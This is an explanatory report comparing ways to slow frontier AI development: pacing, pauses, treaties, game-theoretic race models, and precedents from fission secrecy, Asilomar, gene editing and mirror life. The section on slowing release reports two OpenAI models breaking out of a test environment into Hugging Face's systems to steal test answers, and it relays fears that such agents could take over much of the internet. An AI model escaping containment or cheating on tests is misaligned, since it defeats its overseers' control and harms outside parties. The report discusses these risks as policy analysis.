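# Strategies for slowing AI development: cultural influence, pauses and treaties compared

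## What it means to slow AI, and three ways to attempt it

Slowing AI development means reducing the rate at which companies produce more capable AI systems. The debate is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Campaigners have asked for a slowdown since at least 2023. By the autumn of 2026, several of these companies' chief executives were asking for one too, while others in the industry argued against it. People who talk about slowing AI can disagree widely about how much to slow it and what would make a company comply.

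The pace of AI development depends on researchers, who devise and test new methods; chips, which supply compute, the calculation that goes into training and running a model; money, which pays for both; and, most recently, AI's own work on AI. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to The Irish Times (2026). OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. People still choose the research priorities at OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's AI agents four to eight hours still required a human to step in at least once. When AI systems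 do the research that produces more capable AI systems, the process is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form no human would direct the steps.

Limiting any of these inputs can slow AI development. Researchers can refuse to do certain work, investors can withhold money, and governments can restrict chips. As AI does more of the research, a company needs fewer researchers to cooperate, which weakens any strategy that depends on persuading them. Physical inputs may then matter more. According to Outlook Business, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic say the current limits are chips, power grids and bandwidth.

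### Pause, pacing and ban

A pause is a halt to training more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition holds. Pacing means slowing the rate of improvement without halting it. A permanent ban forbids a kind of system, such as superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work), and has no built-in end. The line between a pause and a ban depends on the condition for ending the pause, because a pause that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe could last forever.

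Most of the executives who endorsed a slowdown in 2026 meant pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align their models (make them act as their developers intend) and safeguard them, while outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. It does not mean halting model training. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said progress would stay rapid "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". By that description, pacing is harder to check than a pause, because an inspector with enough access can see whether a training run has stopped but would have to estimate how fast a company would otherwise have gone to tell whether it is pacing.

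Slowing development also differs from slowing release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that US officials held back several finished models in the early summer of 2026: Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. A presidential order that June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. During a delay, a company can keep training and can use the unreleased model in its own research, though a long enough delay might cut the revenue that pays for the next model. Release rules also don't cover what happens inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems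 of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Why some people want a slower pace and others do not

Amodei's main reason for slowing AI is that capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the systems. He argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. His other reason is the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, no better aligned but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he concedes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

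Opponents can use that concession to argue that if safety researchers need powerful models to study, slowing model development also slows safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) states this argument and responds that a race pulls labour and time away from safety, so developers reach each new level of capability having done less safety work than they would have at a slower pace. Nobody knows how hard the remaining safety problems are, so neither side can settle the matter.

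Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Investors have a lot of money at stake in rapid progress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on the AI story, and that US companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says market forces already make companies careful and that no new laws are necessary. Others distrust the companies' motives. In Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, tells the companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down is purely altruistic, and several investors accuse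 Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its own lead. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, rejects the premise that self-improving software leads to an all-powerful system and objects that an effective global pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing.

One can accept the danger and still think that no slowdown would hold. That objection depends on the method.

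### Three routes

Cultural influence means changing what people think is right, normal or respectable, without legal penalties. It targets researchers, executives and investors, and to some extent the public whose opinion they care about. If it works, it produces a norm, a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold through approval and disapproval. At its strongest, it produces stigma, which is lasting moral disapproval of an activity and the people who do it. A company that violates the norm breaks no law and keeps its profits, but it may lose recruits, staff and reputation. Disapproval can cross borders without anyone's permission, but it only hurts people who care what the disapprovers think.

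Under national law, legislators must act first, and then the companies in their jurisdiction must comply. A company that doesn't comply faces a fine, a court order or the loss of a licence, but companies abroad face no penalty. The law may also have to permit some coordination between AI companies. Amodei notes that some useful forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back.

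An international agreement requires governments to change their behaviour and then restrain their own companies. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree, which the Council on Foreign Relations likens to an extremely complex form of arms control. If a state breaks the agreement, there is no higher authority to enforce it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds practical obstacles: developers can copy model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and train in secret, and people may not agree on which capabilities are dangerous until after the systems exist. Any treaty therefore needs verification, a way for the parties to check on each other. But the Internet Governance Project argues that even if monitors caught every violation, the complying governments could not force a large and powerful one back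 into line, though they could resume their own development or refuse to sell chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage or even bomb data centres, and they warn that it could escalate to nuclear war.

### Two companies and a penalty

A small example shows how much the type of penalty matters. Two companies each decide once whether to slow or race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both slow and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A company that expects its rival to slow does better by racing (4 against 3), and so does a company that expects its rival to race (2 against 1). Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, to which Axios compared the AI companies' situation.

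Now add a cost of 1.5 for racing, in two different ways. The table gives one company's payoff.

| What the companies do | No penalty | Legal penalty on any racing | Disapproval only if the other slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This one races, the other slows | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| This one slows, the other races | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Under the legal penalty, slowing is better for a company whatever its rival does (3 versus 2.5 if the rival slows, 1 versus 0.5 if it races). Neither company has to trust the other, but both have to believe that the regulator will enforce the penalty. Without the penalty, racing gains a company 1 in either case, so if the regulator catches a racer with probability *q*, the expected penalty of 1.5*q* has to exceed 1. The regulator must therefore catch racers more than two-thirds of the time or impose a larger penalty.

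Disapproval works differently because it depends on what the other company does. A company that races while its rival holds back stands out, but when both race, racing seems normal and neither can criticize the other. Each company therefore does better by matching what it expects its rival to do. If the rival slows, slowing has a payoff of 3 and racing 2.5. If the rival races, racing has a payoff of 2 and slowing 1. Both companies slowing and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither company gains by switching alone.

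Which outcome occurs depends on what the companies expect. Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Slowing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. More generally, if disapproval reduces a company's payoff by *d*, the threshold is 1/*d*. Doubling the disapproval to 3 lowers the threshold to one-third, while disapproval of 1 or less never makes slowing the better choice. However large *d* is, a company that is certain its rival will race will race too, even if its managers sincerely believe that everyone should slow down.

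The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri built a general theory of norms on this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains her claim that a norm of cooperation turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game with two stable outcomes. On her account, people follow a norm when they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should. In *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (2020), Bicchieri and Sontuoso model a person's loss from violating a norm as a product. It includes her sensitivity to the norm and a factor that equals one if she expects everyone else to follow some rule and zero if she does not. Without that expectation, she loses nothing by violating the norm, however sensitive she is to it.

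Expectations can also be wrong. In one survey that the encyclopedia describes, every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. If AI researchers misjudge each other in the same way, a norm could fail even though most of them privately support it. This is a reason to make private views public. When John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' statement of July 2026, he said it helped to establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a thing and knows that everyone else knows it. But changing a norm on purpose is less simple than amending a law, which a legislature can do by voting.

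### What the example leaves out

The payoffs are in dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write mainly about states, start from nearly the same numbers, but with a payoff of 0 instead of 1 for slowing alone. They cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true of strict dominance, but on their numbers racing still does as well as holding back against a rival who holds back, and better against a rival who races. They look to cooperation and deterrence to break the tie.

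In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe play scores more in every round, and two unsafe players score more than two safe ones. But the risk of disaster accumulates over the race. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points, and two unsafe players can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so playing safe scores better on average once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent.

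Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, go further and let two firms adjust their speed continuously, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full racing speed. Once capabilities pull ahead of safety, a disaster can occur, which ends both firms' profits. Firms that start level, with safety just keeping up, do better pacing together than racing together when the effective rate of disaster under racing exceeds the profit growth that pacing gives up. That growth is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *α* measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit and *β* how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. If racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety moves at half speed, the threshold is a disaster risk of roughly 5 percent a year.

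However, pacing is not always stable, even when all developers would be better off pacing together. In their model, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable without any law or norm, and the outcome again depends on what developers expect each other to do. This suggests that persuasion could also work by convincing executives that the danger is greater than they thought, without making anyone ashamed of racing.

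Secrecy makes it harder to slow AI development. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and Fudenberg and Koh find that longer delays make it more attractive to cheat on a slower pace by speeding up.

A larger number of companies probably also makes it harder. Each must guess what many others will do, and those others may not agree that racing deserves disapproval. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, says each company should handle its own safety at its own pace. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists five conditions that favour cooperation. Four correspond to the payoffs in the example: a large shared gain from cooperating, a large shared loss from failing to, little advantage in defecting alone and little risk in cooperating alone. The fifth is trust, which corresponds to *p*.

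Rival states are the largest omission. No legislature can fine both an American and a Chinese company for racing, so the two would face the legal penalty in the table only if their governments created it by treaty. Disapproval may also have little effect if developers in one country care little what people in the other think.

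## How scientists have held back from a technology, and how norms spread, 1939 to 2024

In 1939, physicists faced the problem of the distant rival and tried to solve it with letters and telegrams. Their attempt and three later ones by biologists are the closest precedents for slowing a technology by persuasion. In each case, scientists asked other scientists to hold back, mostly before any law required it. One attempt collapsed within weeks, and another persuaded a whole field to comply.

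### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had worried for years about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. In January 1939 he learned that uranium atoms split, though nobody yet knew whether they released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction unlikely and regarded publication as basic to scientific morality.

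By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission does release neutrons, roughly two per split. Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia on the day they finished writing up the result. Szilard and Edward Teller now pressed for secrecy, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to abide by the majority. Their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts in private. Leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that the secret could be kept.

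The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, but Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he could not believe that everyone would honour a pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If someone else published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A garbled American news release had also made it look as if the main result was already out. In terms of the game between two companies, Joliot put the chance of others holding back well below the threshold. Weart thinks he might have taken the scheme more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to him.

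The Columbia group stopped withholding its results after about three weeks. On 22 April 1939 the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. This prompted a British physicist to warn his government and German scientists to write to theirs.

A year later the physicists did manage to censor themselves, again without the government. When Szilard asked a federal committee for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee of physicists read every fission paper before publication. (Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates Breit's proposal to April, while Weart puts it around June.) The editors agreed, and within a few weeks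 the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, writing as France was falling, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

One of the withheld results was Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so is suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, abandoned it and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Nuclear weapons data became secret by law after the war, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The physicists held back publication but continued the research, and many of them had built the bomb by 1945. Their success is good evidence that a scientific community can control what it publishes during a war, but much weaker evidence that it will decline to build something.

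### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

Molecular biologists went further and stopped some experiments. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A younger biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object. Berg consulted others and postponed the work. Many laboratories could soon do similar experiments, because better tools made it easier to join DNA from different organisms into what biologists call recombinant DNA.

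In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria or viruses. The letter's eleven signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the technique and so were restricting themselves. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

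The halt lasted seven months. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that everyone observed it, although many scientists resented it. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from twelve countries outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a fractious meeting. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer demanded to know what had changed in six months. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained legal liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the scientists' research. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning they approved a statement that most work could resume under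 safeguards, with four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voting against it.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, adopted the statement as interim rules the following day. It issued full guidelines in June 1976, which made the biologists' norm a condition of funding. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, but none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The NIH relaxed the rules in 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had done no harm.

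People still disagree about whether this was a success. The fears turned out to be exaggerated, as Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, some scientists therefore remember Asilomar as a needless disruption of their work, and some critics remember it as a self-serving way to keep regulators out. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the approach preserved scientists' autonomy for a while but bred distrust in the long run.

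Berg himself doubted that the method would work as well elsewhere. He argued that it worked in 1975 because the scientists doing the research raised the alarm themselves, somewhat against their own interests, and settled the matter before an entrenched opposition could form. He expected it to fail where economic self-interest or deep moral disagreement divided people. One of his examples was altering genes that pass to future generations.

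### Heritable gene editing, 2015 to 2018

Biologists still tried to restrain the editing of human embryos. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which came into use in 2012 and 2013, made it cheap to change a chosen gene. If an edited embryo becomes a child, that child's descendants can inherit the change. In *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification* (March 2015), David Baltimore, Berg and colleagues asked scientists to discourage any attempt to use such editing in patients. In *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), the journalist Victor McElheny recalled how precarious the years around Asilomar had been and worried that irrationality might derail the new debate. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety problems were solved and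 there was broad social agreement.

Most researchers gave up little by complying. They could still edit embryos in the laboratory where local rules allowed it, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease could already have embryos tested. But far more people had to comply than in 1974. A small team with access to a fertility clinic could do the work, and nobody had a list of such teams.

The norm held for three years and eight months. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy, but none raised a public alarm. After the announcement, scientists in China and elsewhere condemned him almost unanimously, his university dismissed him, and a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three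 years in prison.

Some rules existed before the breach. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997, forbids heritable genetic changes in countries that have ratified it. Chinese guidelines of 2003 prohibited what He did but carried no criminal penalty, and China made it a crime in 2021. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of those countries, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

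One could call this norm a success despite its single defector, because three children is a small number compared with the millions born through fertility treatment in those years, and editing an embryo harms only a few people and their descendants. A single defector would matter far more under a norm against releasing self-replicating organisms, since one release could harm everyone.

### Mirror life, 2024

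The biologists who warned about mirror life were worried about that second kind of harm. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life uses only one form of each. The building blocks of DNA are right-handed and those of proteins are left-handed (Greenfieldboyce, 2025). A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and it would have few natural predators.

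In December 2024, 38 scientists, by the count in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, published a warning about mirror life in *Science*. They asked for a moratorium and a public discussion of whether anyone should make mirror organisms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Several of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they know of nobody still trying.

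The scientists were giving up a future project. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that mirror life is more than ten years off and would be very expensive to create. Chemists can still make mirror versions of single molecules, which may be useful as drugs. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have already said they will not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Binding law remained a later step. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action.

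Nobody had built a mirror organism by July 2026, but this is weak evidence that the norm works, since nobody could have built one anyway. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that nearly everyone agrees with the phrase in that title, but adds that prevention is proving difficult. The debate has moved to earlier-stage research, where the same experiments might lead to a new medicine or towards a mirror cell.

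### Are these cases typical?

Four cases are a small sample, and people remember them partly because something dramatic happened. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists other technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many contemporaries thought them inevitable. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that Teller designed. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in all, though he says many need much further analysis.

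People who look for examples of restraint will find them, so a list of technologies that nobody built is weak evidence of how often restraint works unless one also counts failed calls for restraint. Many entries may not be restraint at all. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the batteries of the time were also poor. A government that drops a weapon because it costs too much might still build one that was cheap and decisive.

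Maas replies that the bias runs the other way, because histories give much more attention to arms races that went ahead than to weapons that nobody built. Historians also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He concedes that the motives are hard to untangle and that restraint seemed to come from real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases.

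Both biases are probably real, and nobody has the complete count that would show which is larger. The collection refutes the claim that people always build whatever they can, but it doesn't show how often restraint succeeds. For AI, the relevant success rate is the one among technologies that were feasible, profitable and strategically useful. Maas himself warns against much optimism about restraint in AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judged these features absent or weaker in AI, in an essay written a few months before ChatGPT's release.

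### How one person can stop a cascade

The histories do not explain why Fermi's colleagues failed in 1939 and succeeded in 1940, even though they were largely the same people with largely the same opinions. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how nearly identical groups can behave in completely different ways.

Granovetter's model covers decisions with two options, where the appeal of each depends on how many others choose it. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. He illustrates this with a crowd of 100 people in a square who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one has 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold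 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else joins after seeing only one rioter. The riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and an opinion poll would find no difference between the two crowds.

The same thing can happen at any point. If the person with threshold 50 had a threshold of 51 instead, the cascade would stop at 50 people. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below *x*, and *r* is the share already acting, then the share acting in the next round is *F*(*r*). The process stops at the first level where *F*(*r*) = *r*.

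If the crowd is made up of scientists deciding whether to refuse a kind of work, a campaign could win over nearly all of them in principle and still get only one refusal, because nobody wants to be second. It would do better to find the person who could refuse second and lead others to follow. Breit's role in 1940 looks a bit like this. He had a seat on the right committee and the standing to write to editors, so people who would not have followed Szilard could follow him.

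Real people don't follow thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let each simulated person occasionally act too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3 percent. They drew 100 groups of 100 people at random from a population with an average threshold of 25 and the spread of thresholds at which Granovetter had found outcomes most fragile. Only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation when everyone followed their thresholds exactly, but all of them did within about 25 rounds when people made occasional errors. Sometimes a person acted early, which brought participation up to the next person's threshold.

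This worked much less well in groups of ten, which stayed nearly as unpredictable as before. If the result carries over to AI, a norm among thousands of employees should depend mostly on how strongly they feel on average, while a norm among a handful of chief executives could still depend on what one of them does. Both versions are simulations, though, and neither includes an employer who can fire the first person to act.

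### Hidden opinion and common knowledge

People often conceal what they think in public. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and he set out the theory in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Someone who speaks out against a prevailing view may lose friends or a promotion, but pretending to agree is also hard, since most people dislike living a lie. Speaking out becomes easier as more people do it, and a person's threshold is the point where it becomes easier than pretending.

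A community can look united when its members hide their opinions. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers privately want a slower pace, but each will say so only after enough others have. Two of them need one other person to speak first, one needs two, one needs three, and so on up to 79. Nobody speaks, so all 100 appear content with the pace. If one of the two most willing researchers loses patience and speaks first, all 80 end up speaking. Kuran used this logic to explain why hardly anyone, including dissidents, foresaw the revolutions in Iran in 1979 and in Eastern Europe in 1989.

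The same pressure can hide opposition to restraint. Once favouring caution becomes respectable, people who would rather race also have a reason to sign statements, and public support then overstates private support. The arguments at Asilomar showed that some of the biologists who observed the 1974 moratorium did so with little conviction.

Even sincere private agreement may not be enough for people to act together. The political scientist Michael Chwe (1999) gives an example in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, retold here with four colleagues. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev sit in order around a square table. Each would refuse to work on a dangerous project if at least three of the four refused, but each has confided only in the two people sitting next to them. Ana knows that she, Ben and Dev are willing, which makes three. But Ben has talked only to Ana and Carla, and Ana doesn't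 know what Carla thinks. If Carla is unwilling, Ben knows of only two willing people, himself and Ana, and will not refuse. Ana therefore can't count on Ben, so she keeps working. The others reason the same way, so all four carry on with a project they would have refused together.

If all four hear each other say it in the same room, the problem disappears. Nobody has changed her mind, but they now have common knowledge because they learned each other's views together. A confidential survey that found 80 percent support would do less than a public meeting, even if each respondent were told the result in private. Szilard's scheme relied on personal letters, so Joliot could not see who else had agreed. In June 1940, every physicist could read the news from France and knew that the others were reading it too.

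### The 25 percent experiment

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a committed minority has to be to overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random, showed both the same photograph of a face and asked them to name it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name.

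The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different name. They ran five pairs of groups, with a larger minority of confederates in one group of each pair. Where confederates made up less than 25 percent of the group, only 6 percent of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. Where they made up 25 to 31 percent, most participants switched, and with minorities of 25 to 27 percent, between 72 and 100 percent did. In one pair, the groups differed by a single confederate, and only the larger minority succeeded. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, so the tipping point in this experiment lay between those figures.

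A simple calculation shows why the change is so sudden. Suppose a participant remembers her last twelve partners, about the number that fitted the participants' behaviour, and switches when at least seven of them used the new name. If only the confederates use it and they make up 15 percent of the group, she will reach that threshold about 0.07 percent of the time. At 25 percent, she will reach it about 1.4 percent of the time, twenty times as often. Each person who switches also makes the next switch more likely. Below the tipping point, the few who switch go back to the old name before enough others join them.

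Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure. In their simulations it rises when people remember more past encounters, though it stays well below half. Anyone in an experimental group could meet anyone else, according to their supplementary materials, whereas a profession has cliques and borders. More important, the participants wanted to match and had no reason to care which name won. A researcher who gives up a line of work may lose income and standing even if everyone around her gives it up too.

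In later experiments, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021, *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*) set up groups in which people's preferences gradually shifted away from an established norm, but anyone who deviated from it was still penalized. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become bad for them. This happened even when participants set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. A common understanding of what they would gain did the most to help groups change, which fits the argument about common knowledge.

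*Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Sönke Ehret, Sonja Vogt and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment conducted around the 2020 American elections. In the experiment, political identity could keep people from moving to a new convention even when they had a financial incentive to coordinate. A norm of slowing AI could meet the same resistance if people came to associate it with one party or one company.

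So the 25 percent figure is a poor benchmark for campaigns. It isn't comparable to the share of AI staff who signed the statement of July 2026, for example, because signing is a single act, while the confederates had no doubts and held out in every round. The qualitative finding does apply to campaigns: a minority can have almost no visible effect for a long time and then succeed after growing only slightly.

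### How a norm among states matures

States follow each other too. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of an international norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, advocates called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments, usually through an organisation that gives them a platform. If enough states adopt the norm, a cascade begins, and governments join more to look legitimate to other governments and respectable at home than because the argument convinced them. In the last stage, the norm becomes a habit that officials and professionals no longer debate, often backed by laws and training.

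Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have joined. Many norms never reach a cascade. Which states join also matters, because some can undermine a norm by staying out. Their example is the ban on antipersonnel landmines. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The United States, Russia and China did not sign.

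The norm against heritable editing has advanced furthest of the biologists' norms, and most countries with a policy on such editing prohibit it. The norm against mirror life was still in the first stage in 2025, with scientists and funders trying to persuade others. Because the stages describe norms that succeeded, they are better for judging how far a norm has come than for predicting whether it will go further.

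### When restraint is likely to hold

A cascade can change what most people do, but some kinds of restraint need everyone. Suppose each laboratory able to do a dangerous experiment has a 95 percent chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is 81 percent with four laboratories and 13 percent with forty. Fission secrecy in 1939 needed only a few laboratories to cooperate and failed because one did not. The norm against heritable genome editing had to cover many small teams and lasted until one of them broke it. An AI company that holds back may reduce the overall pace of development even if another does not. But if the aim is to prevent anyone from building a particular system, persuading 95 percent of developers may only change which developer builds it.

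Restraint also lasts longer when people have little to give up. The biologists of 1974 put off some experiments for seven months, and the opponents of mirror life gave up something that nobody could yet make. The physicists' schemes protected the credit for a discovery, and Szilard suggested paying young physicists who had to stay silent. Joliot, by contrast, thought a future industry was at stake. Companies that build frontier AI already have products, investors and rivals, and Berg expected the Asilomar approach to fail in that situation.

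A norm usually needs someone who can penalize those who break it. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, and most American research on recombinant DNA depended on NIH money. He Jiankui avoided such gatekeepers by raising his own funds, according to Chinese investigators. AI companies also fund their own research and don't need a journal's approval, so their staff, investors and chip suppliers are the most likely gatekeepers.

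People must also be able to tell when someone has broken a norm. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a result that pointed to plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. The types of experiment that Berg and colleagues named in 1974 were specific enough for a biologist to know whether she was doing one, but a promise to pace AI development does not rule out any specific act in this way.

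Restraint is easier to arrange early, when few people are involved and little money is at stake, but the danger is then hard to believe in. Szilard complained in 1935 that people would think action premature until it was too late. Later the danger is clearer, but so are the profits. The physicists finally agreed when a military disaster persuaded all of them at once, but by then the French results had been in print for more than a year.

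## The argument for slowing AI by persuasion and stigma, 2022 to 2026

Szilard and Berg asked their own colleagues to hold back. Before 2022, people who feared advanced AI rarely asked for anything similar, although many thought it could end the world. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to explain why in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (August 2022). He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one friendly "fossil fuel community" whose members went to the same parties and sometimes changed sides. He wrote that AI companies and AI safety researchers already had this kind of relationship.

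### Why worried people did not ask for a slowdown

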